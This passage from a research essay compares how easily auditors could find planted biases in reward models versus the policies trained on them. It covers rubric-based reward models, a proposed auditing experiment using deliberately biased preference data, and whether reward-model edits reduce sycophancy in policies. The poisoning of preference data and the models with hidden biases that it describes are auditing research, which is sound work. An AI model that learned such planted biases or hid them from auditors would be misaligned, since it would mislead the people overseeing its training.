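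A rubric also limits which biases a reward model can learn. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations for men and women, then fitted ordinary reward models and rubric-based ones. Policies trained with the ordinary reward models learned the bias, while those trained with the rubric-based ones changed little. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by gender, but none for which treatment the labels favoured. For the same reason, a rubric-based model could not learn a legitimate preference that no criterion covers.

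The loss in accuracy seems to depend on the subject. On prompts about helpfulness and harm, the rubric-based rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with leading neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on the other tasks. Agreement measures similarity to other reward models, which may share mistakes, so the rubric could be right in some of the cases where they disagree.

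### What a fair comparison would require

Researchers could test which kind of model is easier to interpret by giving auditors the same task on both. They would plant a different bias in each of several preference datasets, train a reward model on each, and train a policy against each reward model. One group of auditors would get only the reward models and the language models they were trained from, while another would get only the policies and their starting models. Both groups would have the same time and computing power, and would have to name each bias without seeing the training data.

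The auditors' answers would need to be scored against both what the reward model scores highly and what the policy does. A reward model might give higher scores to poems about chess, but if the starting policy never writes any, training may never bring out the bias. Policy auditors who reported no bias would then have described the policy correctly but missed the bias in the reward model.

Training could also give the policy auditors an advantage, because it magnifies preferences that are too small to show up in an accuracy test. The resources used for that training should count against the policy auditors, since the main reason to audit the reward model is to find the problem before training the policy.

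It is unclear whether anyone has directly compared how easy reward models and policies are to interpret. Anthropic's auditing exercise used only a policy, trained on documents describing its biases, while the automated search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used only a reward model. These tasks are too different for their success rates to be compared. Beigi and colleagues had both the original reward models and the policies trained on them, but they compared the original scores with the recovered ones, not what an auditor could find in the reward models and the policies.

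A related question is whether a correction to a reward model carries over to the policy. Nadaf proposes removing a concept from the reward head and then training a policy, and Sodhi and colleagues call for similar tests with edited rubrics. Encouragingly, policies that Liu, Miao and colleagues trained against an edited reward head wrote shorter and less sycophantic answers. Gaebler and colleagues also found that their changes to rubric weights carried over, but they did not test their rewards with reinforcement learning.
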